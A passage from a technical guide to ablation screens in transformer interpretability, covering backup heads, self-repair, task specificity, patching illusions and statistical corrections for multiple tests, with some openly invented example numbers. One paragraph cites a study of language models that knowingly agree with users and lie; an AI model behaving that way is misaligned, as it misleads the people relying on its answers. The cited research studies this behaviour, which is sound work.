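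A head's importance carries over to some extent between datasets for the same task. Michel and colleagues repeated both of their sweeps on a second such dataset and found a correlation above 0.5 between the two sets of effects. The heads with the largest effects also tended to be the same. The comparison didn't include other tasks, so it is weak evidence of how a head would score on one.

### Many small contributions

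A behaviour can also depend on hundreds of components that each contribute very little. The upper limit described in the previous section doesn't rule this out. In that example, the limit for the 974 unverified heads was 0.09. If ablating each of those heads lowered the logit difference by 0.003, each effect would be one-thirtieth of the limit, but together they would add up to 2.9, which is most of a typical logit difference in IOI.

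Rushing and Nanda saw signs of such a spread when they ablated heads just before the final MLP block. They suspect that about 40% of that block's neurons each change their direct effect slightly, and that these changes largely cancel out but have a substantial total in absolute value. A list of the few most responsive neurons would leave out these small changes.

If many components make small, additive contributions, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the number removed, whereas removing duplicates causes little loss until the last copy is gone.

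### Overdetermined causes

Ablating a single component applies a simple counterfactual test of causation, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. This test fails when an outcome is what philosophers call overdetermined. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would have broken without the first stone, and also without the second, so neither passes the test. The test fails in the same way for duplicate components.

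Backup heads resemble a related case that philosophers call preemption. For example, one stone breaks a window, and a second stone, thrown a moment later, flies through the empty frame. Only the first stone broke the window, but the second would have broken it if the first had not.

A common remedy is to hold part of the situation fixed during the test. When two stones hit the window simultaneously, the experimenter removes one and then checks whether removing the other makes a difference. The equivalent in a model is to ablate a component after ablating its duplicate. When the first stone preempts the second, the experimenter assumes that the second hits nothing, as actually happened, and then removes the first, which leaves the window whole. A direct-effect measurement similarly keeps all later components of a model at their original outputs while replacing one component.

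The effect of ablating a component depends on which other components have already been ablated. Ablating a backup head after removing the name movers can show that the backup is able to copy the name, but not that it does so in the intact model. Joint ablation alone therefore can't distinguish a duplicate, which does the same work in the intact model, from a backup, which takes over only when other heads are removed. To tell them apart, the experimenter also has to measure what the component contributes when nothing is ablated.

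Kadem and Zheng conclude that when components interact, importance is not an inherent property of any one of them. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect, whose loss the model fully repairs, is irrelevant or important but compensated for. The answer depends on the purpose of the screen, because a score of zero is correct for predicting what happens when someone removes the head but misleading for explaining how the intact model arrives at its answer.

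### Following up a near-zero score

Each possible cause calls for a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Ablate the component with its suspected duplicate already ablated | The effect becomes large |
| Self-repair | Compare its direct effect with its total effect | The direct effect is much larger |
| Opposite or rare effects | Examine the effect on each prompt | Some prompts show large effects |
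| Many small contributions | Ablate increasing numbers of low-scoring components | The loss grows steadily |
| A role the prompts don't exercise | Repeat the screen on other prompts | The component has an effect there |

If the experimenter saved the per-prompt effects during the screen, examining them requires no further runs. A plot of all the values for one component can reveal two opposing groups or a few extreme prompts. The average absolute effect and the cancellation ratio summarise these values, but the ratio means little for a component whose effects are tiny on every prompt.

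Direct effects also take little compute to calculate, although they miss components that work only at earlier token positions. To find what compensates for an ablated component, the experimenter can compare the direct effects of all later components before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did. Freezing the final scaling factor during both runs removes the part of the repair that comes from rescaling. A denoising sweep takes about as many runs as the original screen and can detect components that can each restore the behaviour on their own.

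For two components A and B, joint ablation gives an interaction:

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

Duplicate components have a negative interaction, as in the earlier example of subset ablation. If A and B are successive steps in a chain and ablating either one has an effect of 3, ablating both also has an effect of 3, so the interaction is 3 + 3 − 3 = +3. An interaction near zero means that the effect of ablating both is about the sum of their separate effects.

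Testing every pair of components takes 12,090 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small, and testing every pair of heads in a model with 1,024 heads takes 523,776. Keeping one strong candidate ablated and repeating the screen on everything else needs fewer runs, 155 per prompt in GPT-2 small. Any component whose effect becomes much larger is a possible duplicate or backup for that candidate. This can still miss two duplicates that both scored zero in the original screen, because neither would be chosen as a candidate. Pairwise tests also miss a function that three components each perform, since the third still works when the other two are ablated.

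Finding such groups requires some other reason to suspect that components work together, such as similar attention patterns. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses only the model's weights to group heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. One group contained all five known induction heads and two of the three name mover heads. Ablating the whole group reduced the model's ability to copy sequences from earlier in the text by 94.7%.

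The experimenter can also ablate the whole tail at once, preferably with counterfactual or mean ablation, since zeroing hundreds of components would push the model far off-distribution. If the behaviour survives, the model can do without the tail on those prompts. If it doesn't, the experimenter can split the tail in half and ablate each half separately. If neither ablation does much damage, each half probably contains components that can stand in for those in the other.

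## What the few large effects mean

If ablating each top candidate individually has a large effect that recurs on new prompts, the model's output on those prompts depends on these components. Their role may still not be specific to the task, because removing them may disrupt every other task as well.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), one way interpretability findings go wrong is that the experimenter measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. A screen measures how much the metric changes when a component is ablated, but the claim is usually that the component carries out a step of the task.

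### Components that every task needs

The MLP blocks in the first layers are likely examples of components that many tasks need. A token starts with the same embedding in every sentence, and later layers need a more useful representation of it. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks also store knowledge and adjust information about position, though they did not test these roles. Ablating such a block would hurt performance on arithmetic and trivia questions as well as IOI, so the large effect does not help explain how the model picks a name.

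Attention sinks are another general-purpose mechanism. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to often puts its weight on the first token. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a network to reconstruct attention patterns. A few tokens take most of the weight in any given head, and the training worked only after the researchers put the weights on a logarithmic scale. If an ablation makes the first token stand out less, many later heads may spread their attention over other tokens and add information that they normally leave out.

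Some units produce far larger values than the rest, and removing one changes the scale of all the others. Suppose one of the 768 numbers in a vector is 100 and the others have a size of about 1. The vector's length is √(10,000 + 767), or about 104, but it falls to about 28 when the large number is removed. Since the model rescales the vector according to its length before each stage, the other 767 numbers reach the next stage 3.7 times as large as before. This could disrupt any task, whatever the removed unit represents.

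### Damage to later layers

Zero ablation can push later components off-distribution, but a gentler replacement can also have effects well outside the component's own function. To trace these effects, an experimenter can ablate the component while holding the attention weights of all later heads at their original values. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this kind of freezing to find the part of a patch's effect that passes through attention.

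If freezing removes most of the effect, the ablation works mainly by changing where later heads attend. The component may still belong to the circuit, because the S-inhibition heads in IOI work by redirecting the attention of the name mover heads. The experimenter has to look at where the attention goes. If the name movers' attention shifts from "Mary" to "John", the component probably helps to choose between the names. If attention shifts to punctuation in heads throughout the model, the ablation has probably disturbed something more general.

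### Pathways that are normally idle

A patch can also produce the expected answer through a route that the intact model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when an experimenter patches only part of a component's activation. The experimenter chooses a direction v, a vector of length 1, and replaces the activation's value along that direction. With h for the original activation and h′ for the one from the other prompt:

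patched activation = h + [v · (h′ − h)] v

Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could change the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value (here 0) on every input.

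Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along an equal mix of units 1 and 2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change unit 3. The patch used the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using pairs of IOI prompts that differ in the order of the first two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the desired answer. They applied it to the hidden activations of the MLP block in layer 8, which the published circuit doesn't include, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch at the last token reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that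 the average patch makes the model prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP block of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP block has 3,072 hidden units but outputs 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its hidden activations can't affect its output. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those directions, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, where the disconnected part is the one that doesn't affect the queries of the three name mover heads, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. They even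 found a direction with a stronger effect in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard such directions as facts about how a network distributes its representations. They mainly argue that removing the disconnected part can also lead researchers to reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, the direction of unit 3 is (0, 0, 1), and the part that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching with this shorter vector changes it only to 1.8.

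This calculation depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before patching along it, and the output then becomes 5 again. The same happens with the misleading mix of units 1 and 2, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The example therefore can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from misleading ones. Wu and colleagues are still right about the broader point that a genuine direction may have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore.

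They also point out that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure for one component. Several components contribute to the position signal, and if patching each of three components removed about half of the logit difference, patching all three together would reverse the answer.

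Tanyel and Ayvaz use the effect of patching the whole activation as a reference point, which requires no training. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up approximately to the effect of the whole. If patching a learned direction in the MLP block has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole block has an effect of −8%, the rest of the activation must contribute about −55%. The direction has a large effect because patching it alone leaves out the parts that would have cancelled it.

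Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual DAS training, which keeps rewarding larger effects. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as changing the entire input. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. Experimenters who patch directions should therefore always report the effect of patching the whole component too.

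A screen that patches whole heads and MLP blocks doesn't search for directions, so it would have scored this MLP block near zero. But a component's direct effect can mislead in the same way if a later component normally cancels its contribution.

### Li and Subramani's test of specificity

Specificity is how much more a component or circuit matters to its own task than to other tasks. Li and Subramani measured it on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They tested Qwen3 4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

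Every component was scored on each of 1,000 prompts per task, once by EAP-IG and separately by relevance patching. The top 10% of components formed that prompt's circuit, and the task's circuit consisted of all components that appeared in at least half of its prompt circuits. Each task's circuit was then zeroed, and accuracy was measured on 200 held-out prompts from every task. The procedure was also repeated with individual MLP neurons.

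Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is a difference in accuracy:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

| Unit and method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
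| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The component-level EAP-IG circuits would pass many common checks. The same components recurred from prompt to prompt, and the accuracy drop from ablating them exceeded the drop from ablating random components of the same number and type by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. But ablating another task's circuit did almost the same damage. The 5.4-point gap under relevance patching came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps were about 13 points. The other three models' gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

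Overlap between circuits explains much of this. Li and Subramani measured overlap by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, but only 0.23 between EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

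For the Gemma models, the size of the circuits made a large overlap almost inevitable. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and each prompt's circuit contained 24 components. EAP-IG ranked MLP blocks so high that they made up over 90% of the task circuits, and any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 share at least 22. In the Llama and Qwen models, about half to three-quarters of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were heads, but the gaps were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points, so circuit size can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the tests with mean ablation gave average gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points, so the result doesn't depend on zeroing the components.

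Some component sets were more specific to their task. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that appeared in every prompt circuit for one task but not in every prompt circuit for another. For addition, removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on that task and 25% on the others. For the other tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy elsewhere about as much as on the task itself, or more.

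High reuse is weak evidence of a mechanism even for a single task. When Li and Subramani followed another model, OLMo-2-1B, through training, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still close to chance on most of the tasks.

### What a shared component can still do

All six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts per task and recorded how each head distributed its attention from the last token.

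| Head | Attention to the start token | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 76% | 10% |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% |
| 15.18 | 14% | 74% |

Head 4.10 behaves as an attention sink, but the other two heads attend to words that matter for the task. Head 15.18 put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in IOI. Head 9.21 attended to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. Heads like these might perform one general operation that helps solve every task, such as collecting the important words of a prompt. Attention weights alone don't establish this, and Li and Subramani describe the case study as preliminary.

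The ablations can't separate general functions from task-specific ones within a component. An MLP block may process digits in an addition problem and names in IOI, using different neurons or directions for each. Ablating the block removes both functions, so the block looks general even if each function serves only one task. EAP-IG selected components partly by how much their outputs differed between clean and corrupted prompts, but the ablations that tested specificity removed much more than that difference.

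The neuron-level results fit this explanation because neuron circuits were much more specific, although few of the same neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani tested a third kind of unit, the features of sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions from a large set. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and the specificity gaps were 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, but they didn't combine specificity with high reuse.

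Their IOI result suggests one reason. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between prompts. Keeping only recurring units can therefore discard the ones that determine the answer.

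Whole heads can still be specific to a task. Bair and colleagues selected five mathematics heads after excluding heads whose ablation damaged many tasks, and these five mattered far more to word problems than to general language tasks. Li and Subramani's circuits each contained a much larger share of the model, but when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. The models they tested had at most about 4 billion parameters, and none of their tasks required long answers or several steps.

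### Components whose removal improves the score

Some of the largest effects in a screen may be improvements in the task score, as with heads 10.7 and 11.10 in IOI. A component whose ablation raises the score isn't necessarily a defect, because training rewarded good predictions on all kinds of text, not a high score on one task.

A component that lowers the IOI score may still help on ordinary text, for example by reducing overconfidence. Suppose that in ordinary text, when the model gives 99% probability to a name mentioned once, that name is correct 90% of the time, and there is only one alternative. The average prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that follows) is 0.47. A component that lowers the model's confidence to 90% reduces the loss to 0.33. In IOI prompts the name is always correct, so the same component can only make the score worse. This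 could explain heads such as 10.7, but the IOI score alone isn't enough to confirm it.

If ablating a component improves performance on the task, the component may serve another behaviour that interferes with the task. It may also counteract an earlier component, in which case removing both would have less effect than their separate effects suggest. A small improvement may be noise.

Katzy and colleagues improved a model's answers by removing attention heads. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on Java completion tasks taken from real programs. They trained a classifier to predict from the attention patterns whether a completion would be correct, and its accuracy was 55% to 70%, depending on the task. Removing heads that the classifier had linked to errors raised next-token accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made performance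 collapse. They chose the heads during generation, so the gain doesn't show that a fixed set of heads is harmful on every prompt.

The experimenter should therefore test components with negative contributions on other tasks in the same way as the helpful ones.

### Testing for specificity

The basic test is to ablate each candidate on several other tasks. Some should share the original task's format but require a different operation, and others should be unrelated. For IOI, a similar prompt might contain two names but have the place they visited as the correct answer. If ablating a candidate has as large an effect there, the candidate may process names or sentence structure instead of selecting the indirect object.

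Floor and ceiling effects can hide damage on the comparison tasks too, so the logit difference is safer than accuracy. In Li and Subramani's experiment with features, Gemma 2 2B was right on 51% of the Boolean problems, where guessing gives 50%, and on 100% of the IOI prompts. With mean ablation, the mean should come from prompts for the task under test, because a mean from a different task would insert misleading information.

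The experimenter should also measure how much the ablation raises average prediction loss on ordinary text. A large increase means the component contributes to prediction in general. A small increase doesn't prove that it serves only one task, because ordinary text may rarely require its other functions. Removing the four retrieval heads in Xu's model, for example, raised this loss only slightly.

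The table below combines these measurements by task and component, using invented numbers. Each task column gives the percentage of the original logit difference that an ablation removes, and a negative number means an improvement. The gap is the percentage for IOI minus the average for the other three tasks.

| Component | IOI | Completing years | Addition | Capital cities | Gap for IOI | Increase in loss on ordinary text |
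|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP block | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Head P | 60 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Head Q | 50 | 45 | 5 | 40 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Head R | −20 | 2 | −1 | −4 | −19 | 0.03 |

A screen on IOI alone would rank the first MLP block highest, but the block's gap is zero and removing it badly damages predictions on ordinary text. Head P is the best candidate for a step specific to IOI. Removing head R improves the IOI score but slightly worsens predictions on ordinary text, so the head probably does something useful elsewhere.

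Head Q's gap of 20 suggests moderate specificity, but its whole row shows that the head affects three tasks strongly and addition hardly at all. It might retrieve information from earlier in the prompt or from the name of a country. The gap also depends on the choice of comparison tasks. It would be 45 if addition were the only comparison and 5 if completing years were. A report of a specificity gap should therefore name the comparison tasks and give the effect on each task.

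The experimenter can label a candidate with a low gap as general-purpose instead of dropping it, and then patch it between prompts that differ only in the information of interest. If patching the first MLP block still has a large effect when only the repeated name changes, the block carries information the model uses for IOI, and a screen of its neurons may show which part of the block is responsible. If the effect disappears, the block probably contributes only what the two prompts have in common.

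## Separating real effects from chance and selection

A screen estimates each component's effect from a limited set of prompts, and a different set would give somewhat different numbers. When a screen covers hundreds of components, some rank near the top by luck, alongside the components that matter. The experimenter has to work out how high a score chance alone could produce, and then measure the candidates again on new prompts.

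### Noise from the choice of prompts

Below, an effect is the amount by which an ablation lowers the metric, so a positive number means damage. A component's measured effect is an average over n prompts. Its standard error, the typical distance between this average and the one that unlimited prompts would give, is:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. If s is 1.0, the standard error is 0.10 with 100 prompts and 0.05 with 400.

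The experimenter should subtract the ablated score from the intact score on each prompt, then compute the standard deviation s of those differences. Suppose the intact logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, and an ablation lowers it by an average of 0.3, with the size of the drop having a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the mean drop is 0.02. Treating the intact and ablated runs as unrelated samples gives a standard error of about 0.21, which makes a reliable effect hard to distinguish from chance.

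The formula also assumes independent prompts. If a head's effect depends mainly on the sentence template, 1,000 prompts from 15 templates give hardly a better estimate of its effect on new templates than one prompt from each template would. Bootstrapping over templates can account for this. The experimenter draws templates at random with replacement, recomputes the average effect from the prompts in the drawn templates, repeats this a few thousand times and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

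### A screen of 1,000 components

Suppose a model has 1,000 components. Ten have a true effect of 0.30, the other 990 have none, and every measured effect has a standard error of 0.10. A one-sided test at the 5% level accepts any component that scores above 1.645 standard errors, or 0.16. (To catch components that hurt performance as well, the experimenter would use a two-sided test with a cut-off of 1.96 standard errors.)

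Each of the 990 components without an effect has a 5% chance of passing the screen, so about 50 pass. Each of the ten components with a true effect of 0.30 has a 91% chance, so about nine pass. The screen therefore returns about 59 hits, and about five in six of them are false.

Raising the cut-off can't cleanly separate the components that matter from the 990 that have no effect. If the errors are independent, the highest score among those 990 should be about 0.32, which is above the true effect of the components that matter.

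The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5%. Here each component must pass at the 0.005% level, which requires a score of 0.39. False hits almost disappear, but only about two of the ten real components pass.

### Why the top scores are too high

The two components that pass the Bonferroni cut-off have real effects, but they also needed positive measurement error to pass. Their average score is about 0.44, nearly 50% above their true effect of 0.30. This bias arises because the same prompts are used to select the components and to measure their effects. A component with a positive error is more likely to be selected, and its reported effect still includes that error.

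A plain top-ten list has the same problem. In the example, it would contain about six components with real effects and four with none. The ten components' scores would average 0.34, but only 0.19 on new prompts.

The remedy is to select components on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Rerunning the original prompts doesn't help, because the model gives the same outputs and therefore the same errors. Suppose the experimenter retests the 59 hits on 400 new prompts, which halves the standard error to 0.05, and corrects for 59 tests. A component must then score at least 0.16 to pass. Nearly all of the nine real components pass, and the expected number of false hits is 0.04.

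If the original screen used 100 prompts, the two stages together take 123,600 ablated runs. A single larger screen with the same number of runs and a Bonferroni correction would find about three of the ten real components. The two-stage design does better because it tests the few components that might matter on more prompts each.

The second set of prompts must not be used for any earlier decision, including the choice of metric, replacement value and number of candidates. Bair and colleagues, for example, recommend keeping the screening settings for which ablating the top heads does the most damage. Choosing settings this way is also a form of selection, so the damage needs to be measured again on new problems.

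### Controlling the share of false hits

Bonferroni guards against even one false hit, which is stricter than a shortlist needs. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed an alternative in 1995 that limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits. It uses p-values. A component's p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as its own if it had no effect. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a tolerable share q, and finds the last position k at which:

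p-value number k ≤ q × k / m

Every component up to that position is a hit. The cut-off becomes more lenient as hits accumulate, since five false hits among 100 do less harm than five among six. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation between them.

| Procedure in the example | Score needed | Real components found (of 10) | Expected false hits |
|---|---|---|---|
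| 5% test, no correction | 0.16 | 9 | 50 |
| False-discovery rate of 10% | about 0.33 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Bonferroni | 0.39 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 5% test, then corrected retest on new prompts | 0.16 in both stages | 9 | 0.04 |

The gain over Bonferroni is modest here because real effects are rare and weak. If 100 of the 1,000 components had an effect of 0.30, the same procedure would find about 72 of them along with seven false hits, while Bonferroni would find 19.

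*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit, applies this correction to 18 tests from six models and three types of intervention, and 14 remain significant at 5%. In Qwen3-8B, two of the three interventions gave a corrected p-value of 1.0, but the behaviour was at its ceiling, so this is weak evidence that the circuit is irrelevant in that model. The correction accounts only for the tests included in it. If an experimenter tried 30 sets of heads and then tested the best one in six models on the same prompts, a correction for six tests would be far too small.

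### What to compare an effect with

In the tests so far, the null hypothesis is that an effect is zero. Almost no ablation has an effect of exactly zero, because removing any component at least changes how the final vector is rescaled. With enough prompts, almost every component's effect therefore becomes statistically significant. If s is 1.0, 100,000 prompts give a standard error of about 0.003, so an effect of 0.01 is more than three standard errors from zero even though it is too small to matter.

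One solution is to decide before the screen how large an effect must be to matter, and to test against that value. Suppose the experimenter in the retest above cares only about effects above 0.10. A component then needs a score of about 0.26, which is 0.10 plus the usual allowance for error, and about seven of the ten real components pass both stages. The report should give each effect with its confidence interval so that readers can apply a different minimum.

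A failure to find an effect needs the same care. The smallest true effect that a one-sided test detects 80% of the time is:

smallest detectable effect = (cut-off in standard errors + 0.84) × standard error

For the Bonferroni test in the example, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is (3.89 + 0.84) × 0.10 = 0.47, so the test will usually miss an effect of 0.30. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits found on common tokens with circuits found on rare tokens and saw no reliable sign that each worked better on its own kind of token. For this main negative result, the smallest accuracy advantage the test could detect with 80% power was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The paper's positive control used small transformers trained on a task with two rules. Ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these transformers, and the same procedure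 detected the difference.

### Matched controls

A matched control asks whether the candidates do more damage than comparable components would. The experimenter draws many random sets with the same number and type of components from the same layers, and measures each set as if it were the candidate set. The p-value is then:

p = (1 + number of control sets with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of control sets)

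Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p-value of zero. With 1,000 control sets, the smallest possible value is about 0.001.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) used a database of known gene regulation to rank the heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. Zeroing up to 50 of the top-ranked heads did not significantly reduce performance, while zeroing random heads as a control did. The top-ranked heads were evidently not the ones the model depended on.

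Controls can match candidates on more than the layer. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by how much more they attended to a target value than to distractors, then ablated only the top 32, using a separate set of prompts. From these it selected eight heads, at most two per layer, by the lower end of each effect's bootstrap interval, which makes it harder for a noisy head to qualify by luck. It paired each selected head with a control from the same layer that shared its keys and values and was similar in measures such as output size. It did not use ablation effects to choose the controls, because that would bias the comparison. On 256 further prompts, ablating the eight selected heads did much more damage than ablating the controls, with both mean and zero ablation.

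The result also depends on which components the controls are drawn from. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared removing published circuits with removing random circuits of the same size. Removing a circuit for completing Python documentation did significantly more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model, but not significantly more than removing random circuits from the whole model. Random circuits from the whole model can include parts of the circuit being tested, and removing those parts may do similar damage. To test whether removing the candidates does more damage than removing other components, an experimenter should exclude the candidates from the control pool and report the exclusion.

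Random components can be too weak a control, because ablating most of them has almost no effect. Shi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether a circuit contained unnecessary connections. They compared the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one from a random path they had added. In the documentation circuit, the random connections had effects so close to zero that every real connection passed, even though a few could be removed without hurting the circuit. Likewise, ablating the first MLP block would do more damage than ablating almost any control set, on almost any task. If components pass a comparison with a matched control, the damage is unlikely to be due to chance, but the components may still be general-purpose.

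### The dead salmon and randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found small regions of the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, which was the mistake they wanted to expose.

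*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. It defines a dead salmon as a result an analysis returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its first example is BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through the network and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed an uncorrected 5% test, although the network had learned nothing. The paper calls this the easy case because correcting for multiple tests removes the false positives.

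In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. The paper's experiments on this use probes, simple models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. Random layers still pass on information about which words are in the sentence, and a probe can learn which words are positive. The probes' success is therefore weak evidence of what the trained network computes.

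The paper proposes testing any interpretability result against such copies, using the formula for matched controls but replacing random components with random networks. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which is low enough for one test. A Bonferroni correction for 59 tests would need about 1,180 copies.

The paper says that causal methods also produce explanations for random networks, but the two main studies it cites don't show this for ablation screens. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logic gates and listed every circuit that reproduced the output. They found many circuits in each network, and several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate. Because those untrained networks computed the gate, they had to contain some mechanism for it. The result shows that one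 behaviour can have several valid explanations, which is a different problem from finding a mechanism where none exists.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) report a closer parallel to the dead salmon study in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They tested whether language models contain a variable that records the order of the names in an IOI prompt. They trained a map from the model's activations to a new set of variables, swapped one of those variables between prompts, and converted the result back into activations. The score was how often the model then gave the answer the hypothesis predicted. With a flexible non-linear map, the score reached 100% on held-out prompts even in randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task. With a linear map, it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

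Testing on new prompts did not expose the false result here, because the map had learned to steer a random network in a way that generalised to them. The map's flexibility probably caused the false result. Similarly, the direction that Makelov and colleagues trained still worked after they replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers.

An ordinary ablation screen fits no parameters. If each name is the correct answer equally often, the logit difference in a random network that can't do IOI should average about zero with or without any given head. The screen's hits would then be noise, and correcting for multiple comparisons and retesting on new prompts would remove nearly all of them. A randomised network is therefore most useful as a control when some step of the analysis does fit parameters, such as a direction to patch. It can also expose coding mistakes, since a pipeline that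 finds strong candidates in a random network must contain an error.

A fully randomised model is a weak comparison for a claim about a particular component, because randomisation destroys every ability the model has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists narrower alternatives, such as randomising a single block, using a partly trained version of the model, or shuffling the correct answers. The paper also exempts exploratory work, meant to generate hypotheses, from its framework. By that standard, a screen that only supplies a shortlist needs no formal test, but a claim about any head on the list needs one.

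### Huang's audit of a head screen

Huang used several of these safeguards in one experiment on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four random words. Huang generated 200 prompts and divided them in advance into 100 for discovery and 100 held out. The metric was the log-probability of the correct word in nats (natural-log units).

The choice of hook mattered more than any statistical refinement. The wrong hook zeroed a slice of each attention layer's final output. Its effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct hook, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. A held-out test would not necessarily expose this error, because the wrong ranking could be perfectly repeatable on new prompts.

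With the correct hook, the five heads with the largest effects on the discovery prompts were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Huang compared their average effect on the held-out prompts with two sets of 1,000 controls, one drawn from all heads and one from the other heads in the same layers. To test specificity, Huang subtracted the heads' average effect on simple addition problems from their effect on copying, and did the same for random heads. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers.

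| Measurement | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 144 | 72 |
| Correlation between wrong and correct hooks | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Rank correlation between discovery and held-out effects | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Held-out effect of the top five (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Same, for random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Same, for other heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
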